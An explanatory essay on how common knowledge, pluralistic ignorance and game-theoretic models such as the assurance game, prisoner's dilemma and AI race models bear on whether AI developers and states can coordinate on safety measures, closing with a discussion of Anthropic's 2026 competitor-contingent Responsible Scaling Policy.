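# How Public Expectations about AI Affect Coordination on Safety

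## What must people know about each other before they can coordinate on AI safety?

Public expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are widely held beliefs about what AI systems will be able to do, how dangerous they will be, and what the companies and governments responsible for them will do next. They matter for safety because most steps that would lower the risk from AI put whoever takes them at a disadvantage. Months of testing before a release reduce a company's sales, a pause in training shrinks its lead, and outside inspection exposes some of its secrets. A *safety measure* is a step of this kind. *Coordination* means that several actors each take a step that is worth taking only if enough of the others take it too. The experiments described below use simple games and cartoons rather than real decisions at AI companies, so how far their results apply to those decisions is partly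 a matter of judgment.

### Two developers and a delay

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, are each a week away from releasing a new model. Engineers at both companies want three more months of testing. Each chief executive would accept the delay if the other company delayed too, because neither would then lose customers to the other. But each doubts that the other would delay, so both companies release their models on schedule.

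Neither executive is reckless, and both are right about the danger. A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world, such as that the model needs more testing, and here the two executives agree. A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe. Here both executives are mistaken, because each thinks the other sees no case for waiting. More evidence of danger would not help much if each expected the other to dismiss it. Alder would be more worried about its model but would still release it.

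Now suppose a mutual acquaintance tells Alder's chief executive, in confidence, that Birch would be willing to wait. Alder's second-order belief is now correct. But Birch has heard nothing and still expects Alder to release, so Birch will probably release to protect itself. Alder can work this out, so it again has reason to release. A lunch between the two executives would work better, because each would hear the other's promise and know the other had heard theirs. But the investors, the staff and any third developer would not know about the agreement, so they would keep acting as if both releases were coming.

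The story assumes that each company would rather delay together than get ahead while the other waits. Whether real developers have that preference depends on the payoffs. If they lack it, knowing more about each other will not be enough for them to coordinate.

### Who has to coordinate, and why the public matters to them

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that problems of cooperation range from the interpersonal to the inter-state and have much in common at every scale. AI safety measures raise these problems at several scales at once. Developers have to coordinate with each other on how long to test before a release, whether to pause training, and whether to let outsiders inspect their systems. States face a similar problem when they consider binding rules or mutual inspection, since each government may fear that strict rules at home will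 only send the work abroad. Citizens and employees mostly cannot adopt a safety measure themselves, but they can demand one. Doing so together is somewhat safer, because an engineer who objects to a launch alone risks their career, while two hundred who object at the same time are difficult to dismiss.

According to Dafoe and colleagues, cooperation tends to require that the parties understand one another's beliefs and incentives, can communicate despite mistrust, and can make commitments they will keep, with institutions to support all this. Their large-scale example is pandemic preparedness, where governments have to agree on who pays, report outbreaks honestly, and keep their agreements on sharing supplies under the pressure of a crisis. An agreement among states to limit AI training would plausibly run into similar trouble, and a training run may be easier to hide than an epidemic.

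Governments and companies act on guesses about what the public thinks, and those guesses can be wrong. A minister who thinks voters will punish lost growth more readily than lax testing has a reason to leave the testing rules alone, whatever the minister privately thinks of the risk. For a company, the public includes customers who can switch, employees who can leave, and investors who can sell. An investor who sees a delay as a sign of weakness will react to it differently from one who expects the whole industry to delay.

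Governments and companies also make commitments in front of the public. If Alder announces that it will release nothing that an outside laboratory hasn't tested, everyone who heard the announcement can notice a breach, and Birch knows that they can. This makes the promise harder to break, though not impossible. Alder could quietly drop a promise it made to Birch in private.

### Common knowledge

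A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how this differs from everybody merely knowing the fact. In its example, the students in a class all know that their instructor, Peter, will be late, but each might suppose that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter will be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, that the others know she knows, and so on.

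David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people can act together for mutual benefit only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). Driving is the usual example of a convention. A driver needs to know that the rule is to keep right, but she also needs to know that oncoming drivers know it and expect her to follow it.

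In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. In his parable, which the psychologist Steven Pinker retells in an interview with Yascha Mounk, a couple lose each other in New York before mobile phones exist. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. Schelling suspected that both might head for the clock at Grand Central station, because it stands out and each can expect the other to see that it does, not because it has any special merit as a place to wait. Such a solution is called a *focal point*. Developers who could not negotiate openly might likewise converge on a conspicuous threshold for extra testing, if there were one that all of them would think of.

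*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) uses the example of two hikers to explain why the chain of "she knows that he knows" has to be endless. Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to meet at the top and have split the equipment they need to survive the night between their packs. Both see bad weather coming. The best outcome is that both turn back, and the worst is that one turns back while the other waits at the top with half the equipment. Agnes texts Bertram to suggest meeting at the base instead. The network is unreliable, so she cannot be sure the message arrived, and she asks for a confirmation. Bertram sends one, but he cannot be sure that it arrived. If it did not, Agnes may climb to the top so as not to abandon him. He could ask her to confirm that she received it, but then she would have the same doubt about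 her own reply.

No number of messages can make turning back perfectly safe, and the proof is short. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message does not know whether it arrived. It may have been lost, in which case one fewer message got through, which by assumption is not enough. So the sender should still climb. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a version of this game in 1989 and found that perfectly rational players would never take the better option, however many messages had gone through.

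People can often coordinate through an event that everyone sees, which works better than a string of private messages. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (1998) argues that ceremonies and popular broadcasts generate the common knowledge that coordination needs, so we should ask how public a ceremony is as well as what it means. The journalist Virginia Postrel applies this argument to a presidential inauguration in *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*. The new president's words matter less than the fact that everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching, because people are more willing to support an authority when they expect others to support it. As the political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2005) summarises Chwe, companies pay a premium to advertise during the Super Bowl when they sell things like sneakers or beer, which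 people want partly because other people want them. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, and a new type of computer is a safer purchase if many others are going to buy it.

Chwe's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* adds some field evidence. A soap opera affected villagers when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, and it seemed to work only when each listener knew that others were listening.

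### The butcher and the baker

The cleanest test of the idea is a set of four experiments that Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published in 2014, with 1,033 participants according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined themselves as a butcher or a baker. Working alone, the baker could make dinner rolls and the butcher chicken wings, each for a modest but certain profit. Or they could make hot dogs together, with the baker supplying buns and the butcher sausages. This paid more on days when the price of hot dogs was high. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016), which reanalysed the data, reports that in one version each earned 1.1 for working together on a high-price day, 1 for working alone, and nothing for trying to cooperate when the other did not.

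Every participant learned that the price was high. The experimenters varied what participants knew about their partner's knowledge:

- **Private knowledge.** A messenger tells the baker the price but can say nothing about what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge.** The baker also learns that the butcher knows the price, but the butcher does not know that the baker knows it.
- **Tertiary knowledge.** The butcher knows that the baker knows the price, but does not know that the baker is aware of this.
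- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announces the price to the whole market.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge, and 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an account of a talk by Pinker, gives the corresponding figures as about 10 percent, just under half, and about 90 percent. The gap is large in both accounts, and the researchers found that it hardly changed when they varied the payoffs in the two-person game.

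The middle figure is the most relevant to Alder and Birch. In the secondary condition, both merchants knew that hot dogs would be profitable, and the baker knew that the butcher knew. About half still chose to work alone. Adding another layer of private information made little difference. Krafft and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to take the risk may depend on the weakest link in the chain of beliefs, and that passing information privately always leaves a weak link somewhere. They describe their evidence as only suggestive, since they had few data points to fit. If they are right, a second confidential assurance between developers would add less to the first than one might hope.

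People presumably do not hold an infinite chain of beliefs about what others know. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people instead register that an event took place in the open and infer the rest as needed. In one of their two studies, 57 participants watched cartoons in which two security guards see a student spill coffee. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that the guards held a belief with eighteen layers of "he knows that she knows", too many for anyone to follow. When each guard saw it from a hidden spot, 17.5 percent agreed. The samples were small, and because participants were judging fictional characters, the results are better evidence of how people perceive common knowledge than of how they act on it.

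That 17.5 percent also points to a mistake, because the right figure in the hidden case was zero. Bolander and colleagues found a more damaging form of the same mistake in three experiments with 802 participants, using a game in which the players could have only a finite depth of shared knowledge about the fact that mattered, never common knowledge. Even at shallow depths, people played as if they had common knowledge, said they were about as certain as if they did, and incurred heavy penalties when their partner did something else. This is somewhat at odds with the 2014 result, probably because the butcher-and-baker instructions spelled out who knew what, whereas players in the later game had to deduce it. Boardrooms and ministries are more like the later game, so executives who have exchanged a few private assurances may be more confident of each other than they should be.

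These games are also limited as a guide to AI. Thomas distinguishes a *knowledge problem* from a *motivation problem*, and his experiment contains only the first, because the butcher gains nothing if the baker fails. AI developers compete, and a public announcement like the experiment's loudspeaker message will not make a company willing to wait if it would rather beat its rivals.

### When a group is wrong about itself

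Alder and Birch were each mistaken about one other company, but a whole population can be mistaken about itself. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group misjudge what most members think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes such a group as "confidently mistaken as to where it stands."

The classic example comes from a survey of American college students that the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but most also voted consistently to keep minorities out. The members who had no objection believed they were in the minority, so the exclusion continued even though most members did not believe in it.

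*A century of pluralistic ignorance* distinguishes two ways that people come to misjudge what others in their group think. In a large group, nobody can observe everyone, so people judge the whole by its most visible members, who tend to hold the strongest views. News and social media make this worse by favouring extremes. The review cites research in which people around the world underestimated how much others worried about climate change. In a small group, people can observe each other but misinterpret what they see. Confused students see no hands raised and conclude that everyone else understands. The same could happen in a meeting about a launch date if each worried engineer takes the others' calm for confidence. Surveys would be needed to show whether the public misjudges its own views about AI.

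Telling each fraternity member privately that most of his brothers agreed with him would have corrected his belief about what they thought. But he would not have known whether the others had learned the same thing, so he might still have hesitated to vote first. Reading the survey aloud at a meeting would have corrected that belief and shown every member that the others had heard the results too.

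### Forecasts that change what they describe

The beliefs discussed so far are about other people. Many expectations about AI seem different because they are forecasts, such as that a certain capability will arrive by a certain year or that a rival will never agree to slow down. Unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, some forecasts change the outcome by changing how the people who hear them behave.

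Robert K. Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* gives the standard example. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. Like any bank, it has lent most of that money out and cannot repay everyone at once, so it fails. The depositors made a false rumour true by believing it. Even a depositor who has read the accounts and knows the bank is solvent has good reason to withdraw her money if she expects the others to withdraw theirs. If she acts on this second-order belief, she helps cause the bank to fail, even though her first-order belief that it was solvent was correct.

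A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. A flood warning may lead a town to raise its levees, which then prevent the flood. A prediction of disaster from AI might likewise persuade people to take the measures that prevent it, or it might persuade them that no measure will help. The prediction that a rival will not wait is more like the rumour about the bank, because acting on it can make it come true. After Alder and Birch have both released their models, each chief executive can point to the other company's release as proof that it would never have delayed.

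## When does a developer's restraint depend on what it expects of others?

Alder needs to be confident enough, but not certain, that Birch will wait. How confident it must be depends on what each company stands to gain or lose, and for some payoffs no level of confidence would be enough.

### How much trust restraint requires

A company can restrain itself by spending three months on testing, or rush by releasing its model now. The table gives the payoffs for Alder on an arbitrary scale, with higher numbers for outcomes Alder likes better. Birch's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

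| | Birch restrains | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Alder rushes | 3 | 2 |

This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome but will show restraint only if it is confident that the other will. Let p be the probability that Alder assigns to Birch showing restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4p to Alder, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. The two are equal when p = 2/3, so restraint is the better choice only if Alder thinks the chance that Birch will show restraint is more than 2/3. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so Alder would rush even though it thinks Birch will probably show restraint and would most like both to do so.

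If Birch learns that Alder sees a 60 percent chance that Birch will wait, it can predict that Alder will rush, so it rushes too. Both companies then rush despite having fair confidence in each other, just as they would if they had none. If each had been at 70 percent and had known this about the other, both could have waited. Shifts in expectation therefore matter mainly near the threshold. A reassuring speech that moved Alder from 20 percent to 50 would not change its behaviour, because both figures are below the threshold.

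Restraint is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose Alder has five, and any one of them could take its customers by rushing. Alder still needs to be 2/3 confident that all five will hold back. If they decide independently, the chance of that is p^5, so Alder must be about 92 percent confident in each. At 90 percent, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 percent. Requiring all five to hold back is a strict assumption, since four might be enough in a real market. The result also depends on the rivals deciding independently. If one law bound all five, they would tend to act together, and Alder would need 2/3 confidence in the law rather than 92 percent confidence in each company.

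If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, rushing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint is then better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would wait, it would get 5 by rushing and 4 by waiting. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. No announcement or private assurance about Birch's intentions would give Alder a reason to wait unless someone also changed the payoffs.

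### Which game are AI developers playing?

People disagree about whether AI development is closer to an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The answer matters because a change in what developers expect of each other can be enough to produce restraint in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument that developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the winner stands to gain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, which gives each team a strong reason to finish first even if that means sacrificing some safety. If the winner could permanently shut out its rivals, rushing alone would have a far higher payoff than an orderly tie.

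In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, are less sure that AI development is a race with a prize for finishing first. They point out that arriving first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. They also think the contest may never end, with companies trying to stay ahead from year to year. They still treat competition as a danger to safety, but their definition of the problem covers both games, because it requires only that each company find it best to defect given what it expects of the others, not that defecting be best whatever the others do.

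A contest without a finish line is a repeated game, and repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues note. Suppose the payoffs above apply to each round, and that after each release there is an even chance of another round, which makes two rounds on average. Each company either rushes every time, or restrains until the other rushes and then rushes for good. Two conditional restrainers get 4 a round, or 8 in total. If one company always rushes and the other is a conditional restrainer, the rusher gets 5 once and then 2 a round, for a total of 7. The restrainer gets 0 once and then 2 a round, for a total of 2. Two companies that always rush get 4 each. When 8, 2, 7 and 4 replace 4, 0, 3 and 2 in the table, the threshold is again 2/3.

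This only works if another round is likely enough. With these payoffs, if the chance is below 1/3, no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. A developer that expects the next model to settle the contest therefore faces the one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Trust can also backfire, as in the game that theorists call chicken. Suppose rushing alone is still worth 5, but if both companies rush, the result is a disaster worth −1 to each. Restraint is still worth 4p, and rushing is now worth 5p − (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only if p is *below* 1/2. Alder backs down if it thinks Birch is reckless and pushes ahead if it thinks Birch is careful. Askell and colleagues set such cases aside, but those cases are a reason not to assume that more trust always means more safety.

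These games would be hard to tell apart by watching what developers do, because they rush both in the prisoner's dilemma and in the assurance game when trust is low. Developers may also be in different games from one another. If Alder gets 3 for rushing alone but Birch gets 5, Birch will rush, and Alder will rush because it expects Birch to.

### Nearly common knowledge

If Alder and Birch really are in an assurance game, Rubinstein's 1989 result about unreliable messages seems to imply that they could still fail to coordinate on restraint. His "email game" shows how this failure happens and also suggests how to avoid it.

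In a version with the payoffs above, only Alder's engineers can find out whether the new models are dangerous. If the models are safe, each company should release at once whatever the other does. If they are dangerous, the companies face the assurance game. When Alder's engineers find a danger, Alder's computer automatically emails Birch's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each chief executive sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

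Suppose Alder's machine has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. Alder must therefore think it slightly more likely than not that Birch never got the message. If Birch didn't get it, Birch will release as usual, provided that danger was initially no more likely than safety. Alder can therefore be at most 49.75 percent confident that Birch will restrain itself, which is less than the 2/3 Alder needs to do the same, so Alder rushes.

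If Birch's machine has sent one confirmation and received no reply, it is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation was lost. In that case, Alder is in the position just described and rushes. So Birch rushes too. The same reasoning applies to a company whose machine has sent any larger number of messages.

In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out how close to common knowledge people need to get. A fact is *common p-belief* in a group when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. Krafft and colleagues explain why nobody has to check every level. It is enough to find a single event that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to assign a probability of at least p both to the fact and to the event's having happened.

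A noisy broadcast passes this test. Suppose a regulator announces on television that the models are dangerous, and each chief executive has a 90 percent chance of seeing the announcement, independently of the other. If both see it, each is sure of the danger and 90 percent sure that the other saw it too, so the danger is common 90-percent belief. If each plans to show restraint after seeing the announcement, restraint is worth 3.6 and rushing 2.9, so each does better by following the plan. Each email is more likely to get through than the broadcast, but the emails never raise common belief in the danger above 49.75 percent, because whichever company sent the last message thinks it was probably lost.

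The emails fail because the threshold is above one half. If joint restraint were worth 5 and rushing alone were worth 2, the threshold would be 40 percent, and a single email could be enough. Common p-belief makes joint restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to ignore the broadcast, both will rush, which confirms their expectations.

People do not seem to apply such thresholds strictly. Given the payoffs in the butcher-and-baker game, a merchant who calculated the odds should have cooperated only when at least about 91 percent confident, but many participants cooperated with much less confidence. Krafft and colleagues compared four models of this behaviour, and the best fit was a model in which people cooperate with a probability equal to the common belief they perceive. If executives behave this way, a modest gain in trust makes cooperation more likely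 even when it doesn't cross a threshold. But executives would face much larger stakes than participants in an experiment, and a board of directors might well insist that they calculate the threshold and follow it.

### When a public signal gets too much weight

A broadcast coordinates people even when it is wrong. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin examined this problem in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), using a model in which people want both to be right and to act as everyone else does.

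Imagine many AI companies, each deciding how many months to test. Each wants its choice to suit the true level of danger and also to be close to what the others choose. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the importance it attaches to matching the others. Each company has a private estimate of the danger, with precision β, and all of them see the same public estimate, with precision α. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means a more accurate estimate.) A company that cared only about the truth would give the public estimate a weight of α / (α + β). In equilibrium, the companies in the model give it a weight of

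α / (α + β(1 − r)),

which is larger whenever r is above zero. The public estimate is useful twice over, as a guide to the danger and as a guide to what everybody else will do.

Suppose private estimates have a precision of 10, the public estimate has a precision of 1, and r = 0.75. Based on precision alone, the companies should give the public estimate a weight of 1/11, or 9 percent, but they give it 1/3.5, or 29 percent. The average squared error in their choices is 0.133, compared with 0.100 without the public estimate. Each company acts sensibly, yet a poor forecast that everyone has read leaves the industry further from the right answer than if nobody had published it.

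In the model, making the public estimate slightly more accurate does harm when r is above 1/2 and α is less than β(2r − 1)(1 − r). Some economists took this as an argument against openness by central banks, but Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports it. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never greater than 1/8, so extra accuracy does harm only if the public information is less than one-eighth as precise as what each person knows privately, and central banks are rarely so badly informed. Svensson also showed that when public and private information are equally precise, people are always better off with the public information than without it. In the example, raising the precision of the public estimate from 1 to 10 reduces the error to 0.068.

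Svensson's condition is easy to meet for some questions about AI and harder for others. A developer may know far more about its own unreleased model than any newspaper does, so a widely publicized claim about what such models can do could plausibly fall below the one-eighth threshold. Few developers have good private information about whether their rivals will show restraint, so a public signal about that is more likely to help. The model also assumes that society gains nothing when companies match each other, because the others' losses cancel out one company's gain. That assumption fits speculators better than safety measures. If matching means that everyone tests for longer, society benefits, and the model exaggerates the harm.

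### Racing against a rival you can see

Alder and Birch have so far chosen between two options. In a race, though, a developer can choose how much to cut safety, and its choice will depend on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which several teams compete to finish first. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster. Here e stands for *enmity*, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice, under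 each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly gives a team a better chance of winning but a higher risk that its win ends in disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. It also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which is a loss of half a percentage point. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team cuts safety.

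If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks. It has less to lose, because it will win only if its rival is even weaker. With the same settings, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of just 0.25.

If every team has full information, the gap between the top two teams determines the outcome. The second-place team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will give up all its safety to overtake the leader. The leader can therefore keep only as much safety as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.3.

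The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The top row shows the result that made the paper well known, that danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. The bottom row shows an exception. When enmity is fairly low and cutting corners gains a team a lot of ground, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. They are still safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, though that would be hard to arrange.

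This result is compatible with the case for common knowledge because it concerns different information. The teams learn how *capable* their rivals are, but nothing about whether their rivals would like to show restraint, since in a Nash equilibrium each team already predicts correctly how the others will behave. The model therefore has no counterpart to Alder and Birch, who misjudge each other's willingness to wait. In practice, it may be hard to reveal one kind of information without the other. An inspector who confirms that Birch has paused will probably also see how far Birch has got. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

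The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by adding luck. In its model of two competing states, a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results match those of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

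Whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer depends on how much luck affects who wins. Learning about a rival can lead two states to take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart, and more risks if they turn out to be close. When decisiveness is high, luck matters less and a small sacrifice of safety can win a close race, so the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones. When decisiveness is low, the same sacrifice helps little, and states in a close race have less reason to make it. For the parameters that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology refines an existing one and the route to success is clear. If AI developers can predict fairly well what a larger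 training run will bring, decisiveness may be higher for them than it was for the physicists of 1939, but nobody has measured it.

Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," hoping that the United States would give up the race. But Americans could not check the claim, and the US Air Force, believing that the country was behind, pressed for a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, was a demonstration that anyone could verify. It showed two close rivals where they stood, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its neighbours. These cases fit the theory well, but they were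 chosen to fit it, roughly one for each combination of private or public information and a large or small gap, so they make the mechanism believable without testing it.

In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's carelessness counts, as it would if both sides were running dangerous tests along the way. Each side then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so each takes less care. If the two sides contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, safety in the no-information case falls to 55 percent of what it would otherwise be. This version looks more realistic, because AI companies deploy models at every stage of the contest.

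A large lead is not always safe, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by the same three researchers, a wider gap between competitors lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

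### When developers disagree about the cost of safety

All of these teams agree about how safety works, but real developers don't. One may think that a few weeks of testing makes a model safe, while another thinks that nobody yet knows how to do it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this disagreement and examines which developer an outsider should help with cheaper computing power. In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and some developers believe that a given amount of safety takes more computing power than others think it does.

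Helping the more cautious developer, meaning the one that thinks safety is expensive, is the right choice only if the two developers disagree greatly. When they differ moderately, it can make matters worse. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to be more damaging, it is often better to help the *less* cautious developer. Helping the cautious developer puts pressure on its rival, which responds by cutting corners, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up the difference. If the less cautious developer gets the help instead, it is under less pressure, and its cautious rival will not sacrifice much safety to keep up.

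The finding about very large disagreements also requires that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it no longer holds when every developer can. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them, so exceptions may exist between the combinations they tested.

They also assume that each developer knows exactly what the others believe. Alder might think Birch is naive about testing, but it would still know what Birch believes, so the developers' second-order beliefs are correct even though their first-order beliefs conflict. Dropping this assumption would probably make things worse in the assurance game. If Alder thinks Birch is more cavalier than it really is, it will trust Birch too little and may rush when Birch would have waited. Askell and colleagues describe something similar, in which a company that takes the risks lightly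 sees little downside to rushing ahead, and more cautious companies, expecting this, lose their own reason to hold back.

### What makes cooperation easier

The race models mostly take the payoffs as given. Askell and colleagues are more interested in changing them, and they identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate, by which they mean developing AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too. One is *high trust*, or confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs, and each corresponds to a number in Alder's table:

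- *Shared upside*: joint restraint is worth more. Raise the 4 to 5.
- *Low exposure*: a company that restrains alone loses less. Raise the 0 to 1.
- *Low advantage*: a company that rushes alone gains less. Lower the 3 to 2.
- *Shared downside*: rushing together is worse for everyone. Lower the 2 to 1.

Any one of these changes lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. Regulators can reduce the advantage of rushing by fining companies that neglect safety. Customers can raise the upside of restraint by paying more for products they believe are safe. Public expectations can also affect the shared downside. If both companies came to believe that a reckless race would leave them worse off than losing it, the payoff when both rush would fall from 2 to below 0, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the other did. This holds only while rushing alone has a lower payoff than joint restraint.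 If the payoff for rushing alone is 5, the same belief produces the game of chicken.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If Birch learns that Alder now faces a fine for rushing, Birch has more reason to trust Alder, and Alder, knowing this, has more reason to trust Birch. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can spiral in the same way, and they recommend some forgiveness so that a single misread action does not end cooperation. They suggest that companies correct mistaken beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on shared safety problems, and let outsiders scrutinise their development. They favour opening up gradually and in turns, so that each company risks little if the other stops reciprocating.

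Askell and colleagues' examples from other industries suggest that promises alone do little to restrain companies. Drug companies, like AI developers, want to get to market quickly, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation and liability stop them from racing to the bottom on safety. In the United States, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They attribute this to the nuclear body's arrangement with a government regulator that can monitor its programme and impose real penalties. This evidence is by analogy, and they admit that their framework is simplified. Real companies can show more or less restraint and can fall short without meaning to, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they have kept an agreement.

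### A conditional commitment at Anthropic

A developer can try to solve Alder's problem by announcing how its conduct will depend on its rivals'. OpenAI did this in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. Anthropic attached conditions to its own restraint in 2026.

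Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It was debatable whether this meant pausing even if other developers continued. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant quotes an older piece about commitments of this type, in which a developer promises to delay "if needed," and thinks it would be odd to read into this an unspoken exception for cases where other developers carry on. The piece is about such commitments in general, not Anthropic's own pledge, so it is only indirect evidence of what the company promised.

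Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

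"Competitor-contingent commitments" replace the old pledge. In the main text, Anthropic says that under these commitments it aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same." Press coverage emphasized Anthropic's position in the race more. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

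In the assurance game, Alder's restraint depends on confidence that others are taking the same precautions. In the race models, a lead allows the front-runner to keep its safety high even if nobody else shows restraint. A company that insisted on either confidence in others or a lead before pausing would be behaving much as the models predict. It would also be least willing to pause in a close race among developers who distrust each other, which is where danger is highest in the models.

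How rivals should respond to the new policy depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, a rival that believed the 2023 pledge could have taken it as a reason to restrain itself too, since a partner that is certain to stop meets any threshold of confidence. Under the new policy, each has to guess whether the other will be confident in its restraint. To a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, the old pledge was an opportunity. Anthropic's argument about the least careful developers setting the pace makes most sense if at least one important competitor is in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic may be right about that, but it presents the claim in the policy's main text as a judgment about what is likely, without evidence about any particular company.

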